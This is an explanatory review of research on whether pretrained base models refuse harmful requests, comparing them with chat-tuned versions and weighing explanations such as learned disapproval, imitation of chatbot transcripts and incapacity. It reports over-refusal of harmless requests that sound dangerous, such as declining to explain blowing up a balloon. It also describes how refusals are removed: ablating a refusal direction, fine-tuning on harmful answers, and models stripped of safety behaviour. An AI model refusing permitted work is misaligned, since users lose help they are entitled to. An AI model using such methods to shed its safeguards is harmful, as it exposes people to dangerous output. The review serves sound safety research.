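# How Pretrained Base Models Respond to Harmful Requests, and What This Shows About Harm Aversion Learned from Human Text

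## Base models, chat tuning and what would count as harm aversion

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how text continues. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train it on a very large body of text, including web pages, books, computer code and forum threads. At every position, the training procedure adjusts the network to give more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The result is a base model. Developers then train it on conversations to produce a chat-tuned model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, which answers as an assistant and usually declines harmful requests.

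Base models sometimes decline harmful requests, so chat tuning may not account for all of a chat model's refusals. One possible explanation is that human writing contains so much disapproval of cruelty and crime that a network absorbs an aversion to harm merely by learning to predict that writing. Another is that a base model continues whatever kind of document the context suggests, and some documents contain refusals. These explanations lead to different expectations about what happens when the context changes, and telling them apart requires carefully defined terms.

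### Predicting the next token

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. To produce text, software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Nothing in this loop distinguishes a request from a reply. At each step, the model estimates which token would come next if the text so far came from the same source as the training corpus.

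Chat tuning keeps this mechanism but changes the probabilities. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers feed the model dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust its parameters so that the Assistant's turns become more helpful and accurate and less harmful. The dialogues have a fixed layout, called the prompt template, which marks where the user's text stops and the Assistant's begins. A base model can also play the Assistant. One early method put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that a helpful reply became the most likely continuation. Both kinds of model can therefore hold a conversation, but they differ in the replies they produce by default.

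The word "base" is now often used more loosely than this. Many developers end pretraining with mid-training, a stage on selected and often machine-written text. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) examined the mid-training data of Olmo-3-7B, whose training text is public, and found synthetic reasoning traces, 83% of which open with the word "Okay". A model trained on such data has not learned from human writing alone. Fine-tuning studies also often call their starting checkpoint the "base model" even when it has already had chat tuning, in which case its refusals are no evidence about pretraining.

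### One question in three documents

The request "How can I read my sister's diary without her finding out?" is mild enough to discuss freely. It is invented, as are the continuations that follow.

As bare text, the line could come from many places. If it is the heading of an advice article, an answer follows. If it is one of a list of questions that teenagers type into search engines, more questions follow. If it is the title of a forum thread, the next thing is a username and a stranger's reply, which might be a tip, a joke or a telling-off. All of these are good predictions, but only some of them respond to the request. Even chat-tuned models behave this way when the chat template is missing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a plain request for a poem about cats, with no chat formatting. The model closed the quotation mark and filled in the metadata of a programming notebook,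 without writing a poem or refusing.

A dialogue format narrows the range of likely continuations. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) used templates with base models in which the prompt is the conversation so far, without instructions, and generation starts right after the next speaker's label. The labels are usernames for Reddit threads, and "User:" and "Assistant:" for chatbot conversations. If the diary question follows "User:" and the text breaks off after "Assistant:", the model will likely continue with whatever parties called Assistant tend to write, which may be a helpful answer or a polite refusal. If the last label is a Reddit username instead, the model will likely continue with whatever people on Reddit tend to write.

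The question might instead appear in a news article. If a local paper's feature on privacy in families quotes it as one that a school counsellor hears every term, and the text stops there, the counsellor's comment probably comes next. The counsellor probably disapproves and may suggest talking to the sister, but nobody in the article refuses to help, because no one has asked the newspaper for help.

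### A simulator of many authors

In all three documents the best prediction depends on who is writing. Shanahan and colleagues describe this in terms taken from a 2022 online essay: a base model is a simulator, and the authors and characters whose text it can generate are its simulacra. At each point the simulator has a distribution over all the characters who fit the text so far, rather than one character chosen at the start, and each new token narrows that distribution. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A dialogue agent that claims to have thought of an object has normally not stored one. If the player asks for the object and then regenerates the answer, the agent may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well.

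Applied to refusals, the idea comes down to a weighted average:

P(refusal | text) = Σ P(speaker | text) × P(refusal | speaker, text)

where the sum runs over possible speakers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a prompt gives 60% of the weight to a cautious assistant who refuses 80% of the time and 40% to a forum regular who refuses 5% of the time. The refusal rate is 50%. A different layout that shifts the weights to 10% and 90% brings it down to 12.5%, although neither character has changed at all. A single refusal rate for a base model is thus partly a measurement of the prompt.

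*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends, but their values stay the same, so inferring the speaker makes the text easier to predict. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had chat-tuned models play 275 roles, averaged the internal activations for each role, and extracted the main directions along which the roles differ. The leading direction runs from bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the default assistant near the consultants. They repeated the analysis on the base version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, and found nearly identical directions, though the base model was processing text written by the chat-tuned version. In base models, the assistant direction mainly promotes helpful human types such as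 consultants and coaches. Base models therefore seem to contain helpful characters from which an assistant could be made, but this does not show whether those characters refuse harmful requests.

Shanahan and colleagues also argue that a base model has no authentic voice for a jailbreak to expose. A jailbreak is a manipulation that gets a chat-tuned model to produce what its training was meant to prevent. On their account, when a user coaxes a chatbot into making threats, the output reflects one of the disagreeable characters that a corpus covering all of human behaviour will support, rather than the real base model. The same reasoning applies to a base model's polite refusal, which reflects another of the many characters the corpus supports.

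However, the simulator view can explain too much, because one can posit a character who would have written any output. The view makes predictions only when it comes with claims about which authors a context makes likely and how those authors respond to harmful requests.

### Knowing, recognising, disapproving, declining

Discussions of harm aversion tend to treat as one several abilities that a model can have separately. A model that can continue a detective story in which a boy opens the lock on a diary and puts everything back in place has the knowledge of how to do it. A model whose internal state differs between "read my sister's diary" and "read my sister's favourite novel" distinguishes an intrusion from an ordinary errand. A model that can continue an advice column with a paragraph on trust between siblings can write disapproval. Declining also requires that the speaker who is asked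 for help does not give it. Disapproval and declining can occur separately, since an advice columnist may disapprove at length and still explain how to open the lock, and a person who has never seen a diary lock may decline without disapproving.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measures the gap between recognising and declining. Its authors took three chat-tuned models and trained them on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, after which the models went along with harmful requests in the great majority of cases. The authors then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states. In the late layers these classifiers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The distinction had survived and the refusals had not. (A classifier of this kind shows that the information is present. It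 does not show that the model uses it, and some of the separation may come from vocabulary alone.)

Harm aversion here means a tendency to avoid assisting or endorsing harm that holds across contexts. Marks and colleagues report a test close to this definition. A human in the text announces a coin toss that will decide between a harmless task and a plainly harmful one, and the text breaks off just before the result. The next word is still the human's, so the assistant has nothing to refuse. In one version, the chat-tuned Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the outcome that selects the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time, and the tilt appeared across a set of 50 variants. Its base model typically gave each outcome about half the probability. The preference apparently came from chat tuning rather than pretraining, and it extended beyond the assistant's own lines.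 However, the test is narrow and covers only one model. A base model that has learned that coins are fair will predict even odds, which doesn't show how it would write a character who has to choose between the tasks.

### Four explanations of a refusal

Suppose a base model receives the diary question, or something much worse, and continues the text with a refusal. Pretraining may have given the model a general aversion to harm. Most people who write about hurting others oppose it, and a pattern this common in the corpus might become a tendency that the model shows no matter who is speaking in the text.

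A more modest explanation is that the model reproduces human disapproval where the context calls for it. It refuses when writing as a teacher, nurse or advice columnist, because these people object to harmful requests, and helps when writing as a burglar's accomplice in a novel, who mostly would not object. On this account, nothing in the model itself favours refusing over helping.

The base model may also refuse because it is imitating chatbots. Since ChatGPT was released in November 2022, people have posted many transcripts of conversations with AI assistants, including refusals. When pretraining data contains such text, which is known as chatbot contamination, the model learns that the text after the label "Assistant" is often an apology and a refusal. Its own refusal would then be an indirect result of the chat tuning of other companies' products.

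The model may also just be failing at the task. People often write "I don't know how to do that," and a weak model can produce that sentence, or unusable text, for reasons unrelated to harm. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports an extreme case. Before any tuning in Hausa, a West African language, the model under study refused all 500 harmful Hausa prompts, but it could barely write anything in Hausa, harmful or not. A judge rated 96.2% of the refusals as low in quality and 0.4% as high, and the model was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts.

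The explanations predict different patterns once an experimenter varies the format, the speaker and the age of the training text.

| Explanation | Across formats | Across speakers | Across training dates | Wording, and treatment of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General aversion | Avoidance of harm persists in bare text, dialogue, fiction and news | Persists even for a character without scruples | Present in models trained on text from before chatbots | Reasons refer to the harm; harmless requests get answers |
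| Human disapproval | Strong where the genre invites moral comment, weak in a how-to guide | High for a nurse or teacher, low for an accomplice | Present before chatbots, with little change since | Varied and personal, more often a scolding than a formal refusal |
| Imitation of chatbots | Concentrated in dialogue | High for "Assistant", low for other names | Rare before late 2022, then more common as transcripts and machine-written data accumulate | Stock apologies and mentions of being an AI; harmless requests that sound harmful may also draw refusals |
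| Incapacity | Follows the difficulty of the format, whatever its moral tone | Little effect | Falls as models become more capable | "I don't know" or "I don't understand"; equally hard harmless requests fail as often |

The character without scruples is the hardest test of a general aversion. If nearly all authors in a corpus disapprove of something, a pure simulator will produce disapproval in nearly all ordinary contexts, so it will look averse until the context names someone who would not object. Experiments that use only the dialogue format cannot distinguish a general aversion from simulation, because a refusal in that format is compatible with every row of the table.

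Comparing models by training date does not isolate the effect of exposure to chatbot text, because a 2025 model usually also differs from a 2021 model in capability, in how its developers filtered the data and in how much synthetic text they added. The wording of the refusals helps to separate these factors, though not completely. More than one explanation can also apply to the same model. It might respond to one prompt with moral criticism of the kind found in newspaper columns, repeat a chatbot's apology in response to another and fail to understand a third.

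### Scoring the responses

To test any of this, researchers have to score free-text responses, and the scoring method affects results for base models more than for chat-tuned ones. A simple method is phrase matching. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) count a response as a refusal if it contains at least one phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They note that this catches memorised refusals but does not assess whether the text is coherent or harmful. So they add a safety score from a judge model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, which is a second language model that labels each response safe or unsafe.

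When applied to a base model's output, the phrase list produces both false negatives and false positives. It misses "What a rotten thing to do to your sister", which expresses disapproval and may well be a refusal. It also counts a short story as a refusal because the brother, caught with the diary, mumbles that he is sorry.

The refusal rate and the harmful-response rate need not add up to 100%, because a response can both refuse and contain harmful content, or do neither. If 35 of 100 responses to harmful requests contain a refusal phrase and 20 contain harmful content, 5 might be in both groups because they apologise and then explain the method anyway. The remaining 50 would be in neither group, such as lists of further questions, half an article or nonsense. Someone who saw only the 20% harmful-response rate might conclude that the model avoids harm 80% of the time, even though 50 of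 those 80 responses drifted away from the request without refusing it. Chat-tuned models rarely do this, so the problem is easy to overlook in studies that began with them.

If a model refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often, its refusals are not evidence of harm aversion, so it helps to test both. In their safety tests of the base model Olmo-3-7B, Wang and colleagues label refusal and harmful content separately on 200 unsafe prompts, and they also count refusals on 250 safe prompts in similar language.

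Judge models can also be unreliable. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) uses one judge for harmfulness and another for compliance, and gives examples in which incoherent responses lead to unreliable safety labels. The compliance judge was trained on 2,640 pairs of an unsafe prompt and a language model's response, which human annotators had marked as fulfilment or refusal. A forum thread that breaks off in the middle probably resembles few of those pairs, so a judge's label for it deserves more doubt than its label for a tidy chat reply.

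The decoding method can also distort the result. Arditi and colleagues use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. If a base model gives 40% probability to a token that opens a refusal and 60% to one that opens an answer, greedy decoding will show the answer every time. This omits little for a chat-tuned model that puts nearly all its probability on one kind of reply, but it omits a large part of a base model's distribution, which can be seen only by sampling repeatedly from the same prompt.

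## Direct tests: the same harmful requests given to base and chat-tuned models

The simplest experiment is to give a base model a harmful request and see what it writes. Research on refusal has more often started from chat-tuned models, because refusal appears to result from the tuning. Arditi and colleagues, for example, write that developers fine-tune models to follow instructions and to be safe, and that the resulting models obey harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. This account can be extended into the assumption that refusal develops only during fine-tuning, in which case a base model should not refuse at all.

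### Refusals by three base models

In September 2024 a small team of researchers who study the internal workings of models published a test of this assumption online. They used three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B from Alibaba, Gemma 2 9B from Google and LLaMA 1 7B from Meta. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each base model has a chat-tuned counterpart with the same pretraining, and LLaMA 1's is Vicuna. The team gave all six models the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and used greedy decoding. They counted a response as a refusal if it started with a common refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry".

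On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests (about 144 of 300 responses) and the chat-tuned models refused 90% (about 270 of 300). Many of the refusals from Qwen and Gemma read much like those of a chat-tuned model, while LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests, and its refusals tended to be short and blunt. These models therefore already refused harmful requests before fine-tuning, which nearly doubled the rate. This contradicts the assumption that base models do not refuse, at least for these models and when the request arrives in a dialogue.

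The phrase list probably undercounts refusals by base models. The team expected it to miss some refusals, particularly from base models, because their replies vary more. Chat-tuned models begin their refusals in very few ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to another set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A list compiled from such replies detects refusals by chat-tuned models far better than refusals by base models.

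The base models do not seem to have refused every request. In a further experiment, the team made the models refuse harmless requests by altering their internal activations. There would have been little increase in refusals to measure if the models had already been refusing such requests at a high rate.

It is less reassuring that the prompts had to vary so much from model to model. The base version of Qwen could handle the chat-tuned version's template, so the team used it unchanged. The base version of Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given the Gemma chat template, so the team used a modified template that called the replying party "assistant" instead of "model". For LLaMA 1, they removed the introductory text that Vicuna normally receives, so that the base model would not pick up the desired behaviour from it. These decisions are reasonable, but they mean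 that the 48% is an average over three layouts as well as three models, and that the team chose one of the layouts because the model responded sensibly to it. The team warned that small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably, and advised against reading much into the exact rates.

### Harmful answers from Llama 2 and Gemma

Base models look very different in a second set of measurements, from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The paper mainly studies how chat tuning changes the opening of a response, with untuned models for comparison. It uses HEx-PHI, which contains 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and only those rated 5 counted as harmful.

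| Model | Harmful-response rate, base | Harmful-response rate, chat-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 2.1% |

These rates come from the condition in which the models wrote their own openings. The Gemma base model gave about 280 responses with the highest harmfulness rating, and its chat-tuned version gave about 7. The base models' harmful-response rates fell steeply when the experimenters supplied the first words of a refusal.

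The base-model figures exclude vague or partly useful answers that the judge scored 4, so the share of responses with at least some harmful content may have been higher. Gemma-7B gave fully harmful answers to about six in seven plain requests, which used no tricks to elicit them. Whatever aversion to harm it had acquired in pretraining was too weak to prevent those answers.

### How both results can hold

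The difference in scoring cannot explain the whole discrepancy. One experiment counted refusals and the other counted harmful answers, so a response that was neither would appear in neither count. But if Llama-2-7B had refused 48% of the requests in the HEx-PHI test, its refusals and harmful answers would add up to 116.6%, so at least 16.6% of its responses would have had to be both. For Gemma-7B, the overlap would be at least 33.4%.

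In one example from Arditi and colleagues, a chat-tuned model whose refusal mechanism they had disabled first declined, saying it was an AI language model, and then outlined what the user had asked for. But it seems unlikely that a third of a base model's responses would do this and also earn the highest harmfulness rating, so the base models in the HEx-PHI test almost certainly refused less often than those in the JailbreakBench test.

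Both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B did sometimes refuse as base models, as a researcher behind the HEx-PHI results confirmed in correspondence with the 2024 team. Their harmful-response rates imply that Llama-2-7B refused at most 31.4% of the requests and Gemma-7B at most 14.6%, leaving aside responses that both refuse and comply.

The actual rates were probably lower than these limits, because the remainder also includes any responses that were neither refusals nor fully harmful. Two more examples from Arditi and colleagues show what such responses can look like, even in chat-tuned models. Asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one model agreed to help and then explained that the Earth is round. Another, asked how to make a bomb, gave a recipe for a bath bomb made from baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt. Neither response contains a refusal phrase, and a safety judge rated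 both safe. Base models are likely to produce a larger share of such responses, because they can also repeat the instruction or drift into an unrelated document.

The most obvious reason for the remaining difference is that the two experiments share no base models. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-7B are successive generations of the same family, as are LLaMA 1 7B and Llama-2-7B, but generations differ in their pretraining data and in how much developers filtered it. The requests also differ. A model may readily comply with a request for a fake news article but refuse one for help with a violent crime, so the mix of request categories affects the average.

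The decoding method may matter less than it first appears. Qi and colleagues sampled responses with a temperature of 0.9, which slightly favours the more probable tokens, and a top-p of 0.6, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach at least 60% of the probability. If a base model gives 65% to a token that opens an answer and 35% to one that opens a refusal, the refusal never appears, just as under greedy decoding. With an even split, the refusal would appear about half the time, whereas greedy decoding would produce the same opening every time. The two methods therefore differ on requests where the model is nearly undecided, and this could move the average in either direction.

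The prompt template could easily have a larger effect. The 2024 team used templates that presented the text as a conversation with an assistant, and adjusted them until the models responded sensibly. The further a prompt moves from that layout, the less likely a base model is to continue it with a refusal. The two experiments therefore do not contradict each other, since the models, requests and layouts they used have very little in common.

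### Llama 3 on twenty prompts

Tests of newer models have not settled the matter. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) tested 14 models to check a tool that looks for signs of missing or altered safety training. Two were base models from Meta's Llama 3 series, whose official chat-tuned versions were also tested. Each model received 20 JailbreakBench requests from nine categories, with greedy decoding. A script classified each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a compliant answer by searching its first 250 characters for refusal phrases.

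The base version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 75% of the requests and its chat-tuned version with 57%. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B the figures were 88% and 30%. (Percentages such as 57 and 88 are not possible with 20 whole prompts, so a partial answer presumably counted as half.)

With only twenty prompts, the estimates are imprecise. For Llama-3.1-8B, the base and chat-tuned models differ by three and a half prompts. If we treat the prompts as independent trials, the 95% interval is about 53% to 89% for the base model and about 36% to 76% for the chat-tuned model. These intervals overlap too much to establish a difference. For Llama-3.2-3B, the intervals are about 67% to 96% for the base model and 15% to 52% for the chat-tuned model, so chat tuning clearly had an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

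The intervals don't include uncertainty from the scoring. The script counted any response without a refusal phrase as compliance, which would presumably include unrelated text and disapproval worded differently. The base-model figures are therefore best read as upper limits on harmful answers.

Results for the chat-tuned models show how much such figures can depend on the test. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model Messenger had tested, on two other collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. Their judge, a large language model, rated 7% and 4% of the responses as compliant, compared with 57% in Messenger's test on JailbreakBench. The requests may account for much of this difference, since JailbreakBench includes categories such as expert advice and government decision-making, in which a chat model might answer a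 borderline request. If measured compliance can differ by a factor of eight or more for a finished product with a fixed template, differences of ten or twenty percentage points between base models in different experiments mean little.

With that caution, the three direct comparisons can be set side by side.

| | Test of September 2024 | Qi and colleagues | Messenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 from JailbreakBench | 330 from HEx-PHI | 20 from JailbreakBench |
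| Base models | Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B, LLaMA 1 7B | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B |
| Decoding | Greedy | Sampling | Greedy |
| What counts | Response starts with a refusal phrase | Judge gives the highest harmfulness rating | No refusal phrase near the start; partial answers apparently count half |
| Base models | 48% refused on average | 68.6% and 85.4% harmful | 75% and 88% compliant |
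| Chat-tuned models | 90% refused on average | 0% and 2.1% harmful | 57% and 30% compliant |

In all three tests, chat-tuned models refuse more or produce less harm than their base versions, but the base models' refusal rates vary much more. The Llama 3 base models refused at most about a quarter of their 20 requests, even though they are newer than all three models in the 2024 test and the requests came from the same collection. The layout of the prompt may again be part of the reason. Messenger applied a chat template where the model's software supplied one. Base models often come without one, and the request then reaches the model as bare text.

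### Chat tuning without safety examples

A base model and its official chat version differ in at least two ways. Developers have trained the chat version to reply as an assistant, and they have usually also shown it refusals or rewarded it for refusing. If pretraining leaves a strong aversion to harm that base models express unreliably, training a model to hold a conversation might be enough to make it express that aversion reliably. In that case, a model tuned only to be helpful would refuse most harmful requests even if its tuning data contained no refusals.

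The closest to such a model in Messenger's test is the Dolphin family, whose developers removed refusals from its tuning conversations. Dolphin 2.9.4, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 82% of the 20 requests, compared with 75% for the base model. That difference is about one and a half requests and could easily be chance. An earlier Dolphin model based on Llama 3 complied with 95%. Learning to reply as an assistant evidently did not make these models refuse more.

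Dolphin is an imperfect control because its developers chose its tuning data to produce a model that would not refuse. A model tuned on ordinary helpful conversations, by people with no particular view on refusals, would be better evidence. The official chat version of Mistral 7B may be close to this. In Kim and Kim's tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with 69% of the AdvBench requests and 78% of those in MaliciousInstruct. On the same two collections, Gemma-2-9B-it complied with 3% and 4%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 13% and 25%. The same Mistral model complied with 95% of Messenger's 20 prompts.

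Mistral's model therefore converses as an assistant and mostly complies with requests. Mistral has not disclosed its tuning data, so we can only infer that the data contained few refusals. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model develops a general aversion to harm on its own once it has learned to act as an assistant.

Kim and Kim also ran what was in effect the opposite experiment. They tuned the base version of the same Mistral model on 1,024 general instructions with helpful answers and 256 harmful requests with responses that declined. In the three main versions, which differed in how the responses declined, the tuned models complied with between 1% and 5% of AdvBench requests and between 0% and 6% of MaliciousInstruct requests. The official model had the same pretraining but different tuning, and it complied with around 70% of the same harmful requests, compared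 with around 3% for these models.

The effect also appeared in other models. After the same treatment, the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B complied with no more than 6% of harmful requests, as did models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Similarly, Bianchi and colleagues, who compiled the safety examples that Kim and Kim drew on, reported in 2023 that LLaMA models became substantially safer when safety examples made up just 3% of the tuning data.

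On the simulator view, 256 examples are enough because the base model can already continue a text as a cautious assistant, among many other characters, and tuning only has to make that character the default. The refusals of the three base models in the 2024 test fit this account, since they show that the behaviour was available before any tuning. But the small number of examples does not prove the simulator view. Kim and Kim trained on their data ten times, and "open with an apology when the request mentions something dangerous" is a fairly simple rule, which a capable model might learn quickly even if it had rarely written a refusal before.

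Kim and Kim did not train a version on the 1,024 general instructions alone, which would have isolated the effect of the safety examples more cleanly. The direct tests also omit the base version of Mistral, so they don't show whether Mistral's own tuning preserved the base model's refusals or removed some of them. Finding out would require scoring all three versions with the same judge and in the same layout.

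A larger set of models provides some evidence that refusals are easy to remove. Messenger cites a 2025 survey by Benjamin Sokhansanj that identified 8,608 online repositories of models with modified safety behaviour. The modified models complied with unsafe requests 74% to 80% of the time, compared with 19% for the originals. Many of them were chat-tuned models whose refusals were removed later, so they can't substitute for a helpfulness-only control. But their compliance rates show that the knowledge and disapproval acquired in pretraining don't reliably make a model refuse once the refusals from chat tuning are gone.

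### A refusal rate and the reasons behind it

Direct prompting measures how often a model refuses in one format. The results show that base models sometimes refuse, and the high harmful-response rates of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B show that pretraining does not reliably prevent harmful answers. These rates do not show why a model refused. A refusal rate of 48% could reflect a general aversion to harm, human disapproval learned from text, imitation of chatbots, or an inability to answer.

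The prompt format can also greatly change the refusal rate. Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt used only "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, and 100% when it also introduced a helpful and polite assistant, though many of those refusals were incompetent.

A model's refusal rate on harmful requests can reveal little about why it refuses, even when the format is fixed. Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on responses that opened with a standard refusal sentence and then explained what was wrong with the request. They trained another version on the explanations without the refusal sentence. Both versions complied with 2% of the AdvBench requests, so that test doesn't distinguish them.

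The two models responded very differently to harmless requests that sound dangerous. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained with refusal sentences apologised and declined to describe anything that might cause harm, while the model trained on explanations alone gave instructions. On XSTest-Safe, a collection of such requests, the first model complied 39% of the time and the second 71%. Much of the first model's apparent sensitivity to harm was sensitivity to words like "blow up".

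When the model trained on explanations received a request about blowing up a house, it replied that this was highly illegal and dangerous, without stating that it could not help. Phrase matching would count this reply as compliance, so it would likely miss the responses that would best support the idea that models learn harm aversion from human text.

Kim and Kim also tested whether individual words could trigger refusals. They trained more models on safety examples that included the refusal sentence only when the request contained one chosen word. When the word was "steal", about 51 of the 256 safety examples included the sentence. They then asked each model 50 harmless questions containing "steal". Compared with training on explanations alone, compliance fell from 64% to 52% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 68% to 40% for Mistral and from 42% to 16% for Qwen. Some of the caution evidently spread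 to requests unrelated to the chosen word. In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 42% when the refusal sentence was tied to any of the other four words.

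## Whether the refusals come from human writing or from chatbot transcripts

Two of the three base models in the September 2024 test, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT, so their refusals could be imitations of a chatbot's. LLaMA 1 7B is unlikely to have learned to refuse that way, because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet it refused about half of the requests. The three models averaged 48%, so the average for Qwen and Gemma must also have been about half. In this small sample, the two newer models did not refuse more often than LLaMA. The models' refusals did sound different, which may be due to what each developer added to the training data or removed from it.

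### Chatbot text on the open web

Chatbots' answers can enter training data unintentionally, because crawlers collect the pages where people post them. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the Chinese developer DeepSeek as saying that it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on plain web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data, but noticed that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers also acknowledged to referees that the model will have taken in any AI-generated text already online.

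Hugging Face's *FineWeb* suggests when chatbot text began to accumulate on the web. It counted seven expressions typical of ChatGPT, including "delve" and "as a large language model", in successive snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their frequency stayed roughly constant until the spring 2023 snapshot and then rose steeply. People also use these expressions, and much chatbot text contains none of them, so the count shows the trend but not the amount of chatbot text. Of the seven, only "as a large language model" is typical of refusals.

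More recently, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* On .com sites, the share of pages with signs of AI authorship rose from 1.1% in early 2021 to 9.4% in early 2026. The 2021 figure is probably mostly detector error, since ChatGPT did not exist yet. On .edu sites, the share rose only from 0.6% to 1.0%, so a developer who favours academic pages will collect less of this text. In the July 2026 snapshot, the detector flagged 10% of all pages and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The second figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew Research Center's account of the method.

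Few of these pages are likely to contain refusals, because people usually publish a chatbot's article only if it is what they asked for. Refusals are more likely to appear in posted transcripts, which probably make up a much smaller share of the web. But if older human writing rarely puts the label "Assistant:" before a reply, a modest number of transcripts could supply most of what a model learns about the text that follows that label.

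### Instruction data and synthetic text added on purpose

Developers also add assistant-like text deliberately. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2 states that the company used earlier Qwen models to filter out low-quality data and write new pretraining data. It also states that pretraining included "high-quality multi-task instruction data", meaning examples of tasks with their answers, as with previous Qwen models. The 2024 test used Qwen 1.5, which this statement covers only through its mention of previous models. If Qwen 1.5 was also pretrained on such data, that would explain why its base version had no trouble with a chat template. The passage does not specify whether any of the examples were refusals.

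The Allen Institute for AI has published a much more detailed list for its Olmo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the mid-training mix contains about 100 billion tokens. Reasoning traces from other models make up about 8% of it, and instruction data another 6%. All the sources marked as synthetic add up to about 57%. The developers included the instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the base model for later chat tuning, and found that they also improved its scores on standard tests.

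Part of the instruction data, 1.1% of the mix, came from the conversations used to tune an earlier chat model, Tülu 3. These conversations probably contain refusals. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that a version of the 8B model that had received only this first stage of tuning scored 86.7 on WildJailbreak, a test that includes disguised harmful requests, compared with 65.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is indirect evidence, but a model would be unlikely to score so well if its tuning conversations contained no refusals. The conversations in the mix total 1.1 billion tokens, so even a small proportion of refusals would give the base model many examples.

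In trial runs, the Olmo 3 developers found that a base model readily picks up the patterns of such data. When they left in the special tokens that mark conversation turns, the model kept producing them in its own answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. The developers removed the tokens and separated the messages with blank lines, so the final model learned from conversations without a chat template.

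The practice is older than Olmo 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a mid-training mix for the previous generation that also included instruction data and a lot of synthetic text. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), some of the mathematical text came from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Such text would rarely include a refusal, but it does expose the base model to the style of chat-tuned models. By contrast, *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, and added these dialogues to the pretraining data.

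### Filtering out the compliant answers

Removing text can also make refusals more likely. Google's technical report on Gemma 2 describes filtering the pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances", with the stated aim of making harmful output less likely from both the pretrained and the fine-tuned models. Suppose that before filtering, a share r of the replies to harmful requests in the corpus are refusals. If the filter keeps a fraction a of the refusals and a fraction b of the compliant replies, the new share is

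r′ = r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)·b)

In an invented example, 30% of the replies are refusals, and the filter keeps 80% of the refusals but only 30% of the compliant replies. Refusals then rise to 53% of what remains, even though the filter has added none. This happens only if the filter removes the two kinds of reply at different rates. A filter that discards every page containing a harmful request would remove both equally and leave r unchanged.

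Google's report doesn't give enough information to estimate a and b, but it states that Gemma 2's filtering used the same techniques as the first Gemma generation. In the HEx-PHI test, the base version of Gemma-7B, a first-generation model, gave fully harmful answers more often than Llama-2-7B, even though Llama-2-7B's training data ends in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Other differences between the two models could have outweighed a real effect of filtering or chatbot text, but neither filtering nor chatbot text was enough to make Gemma-7B refuse reliably.

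### Refusals from before ChatGPT

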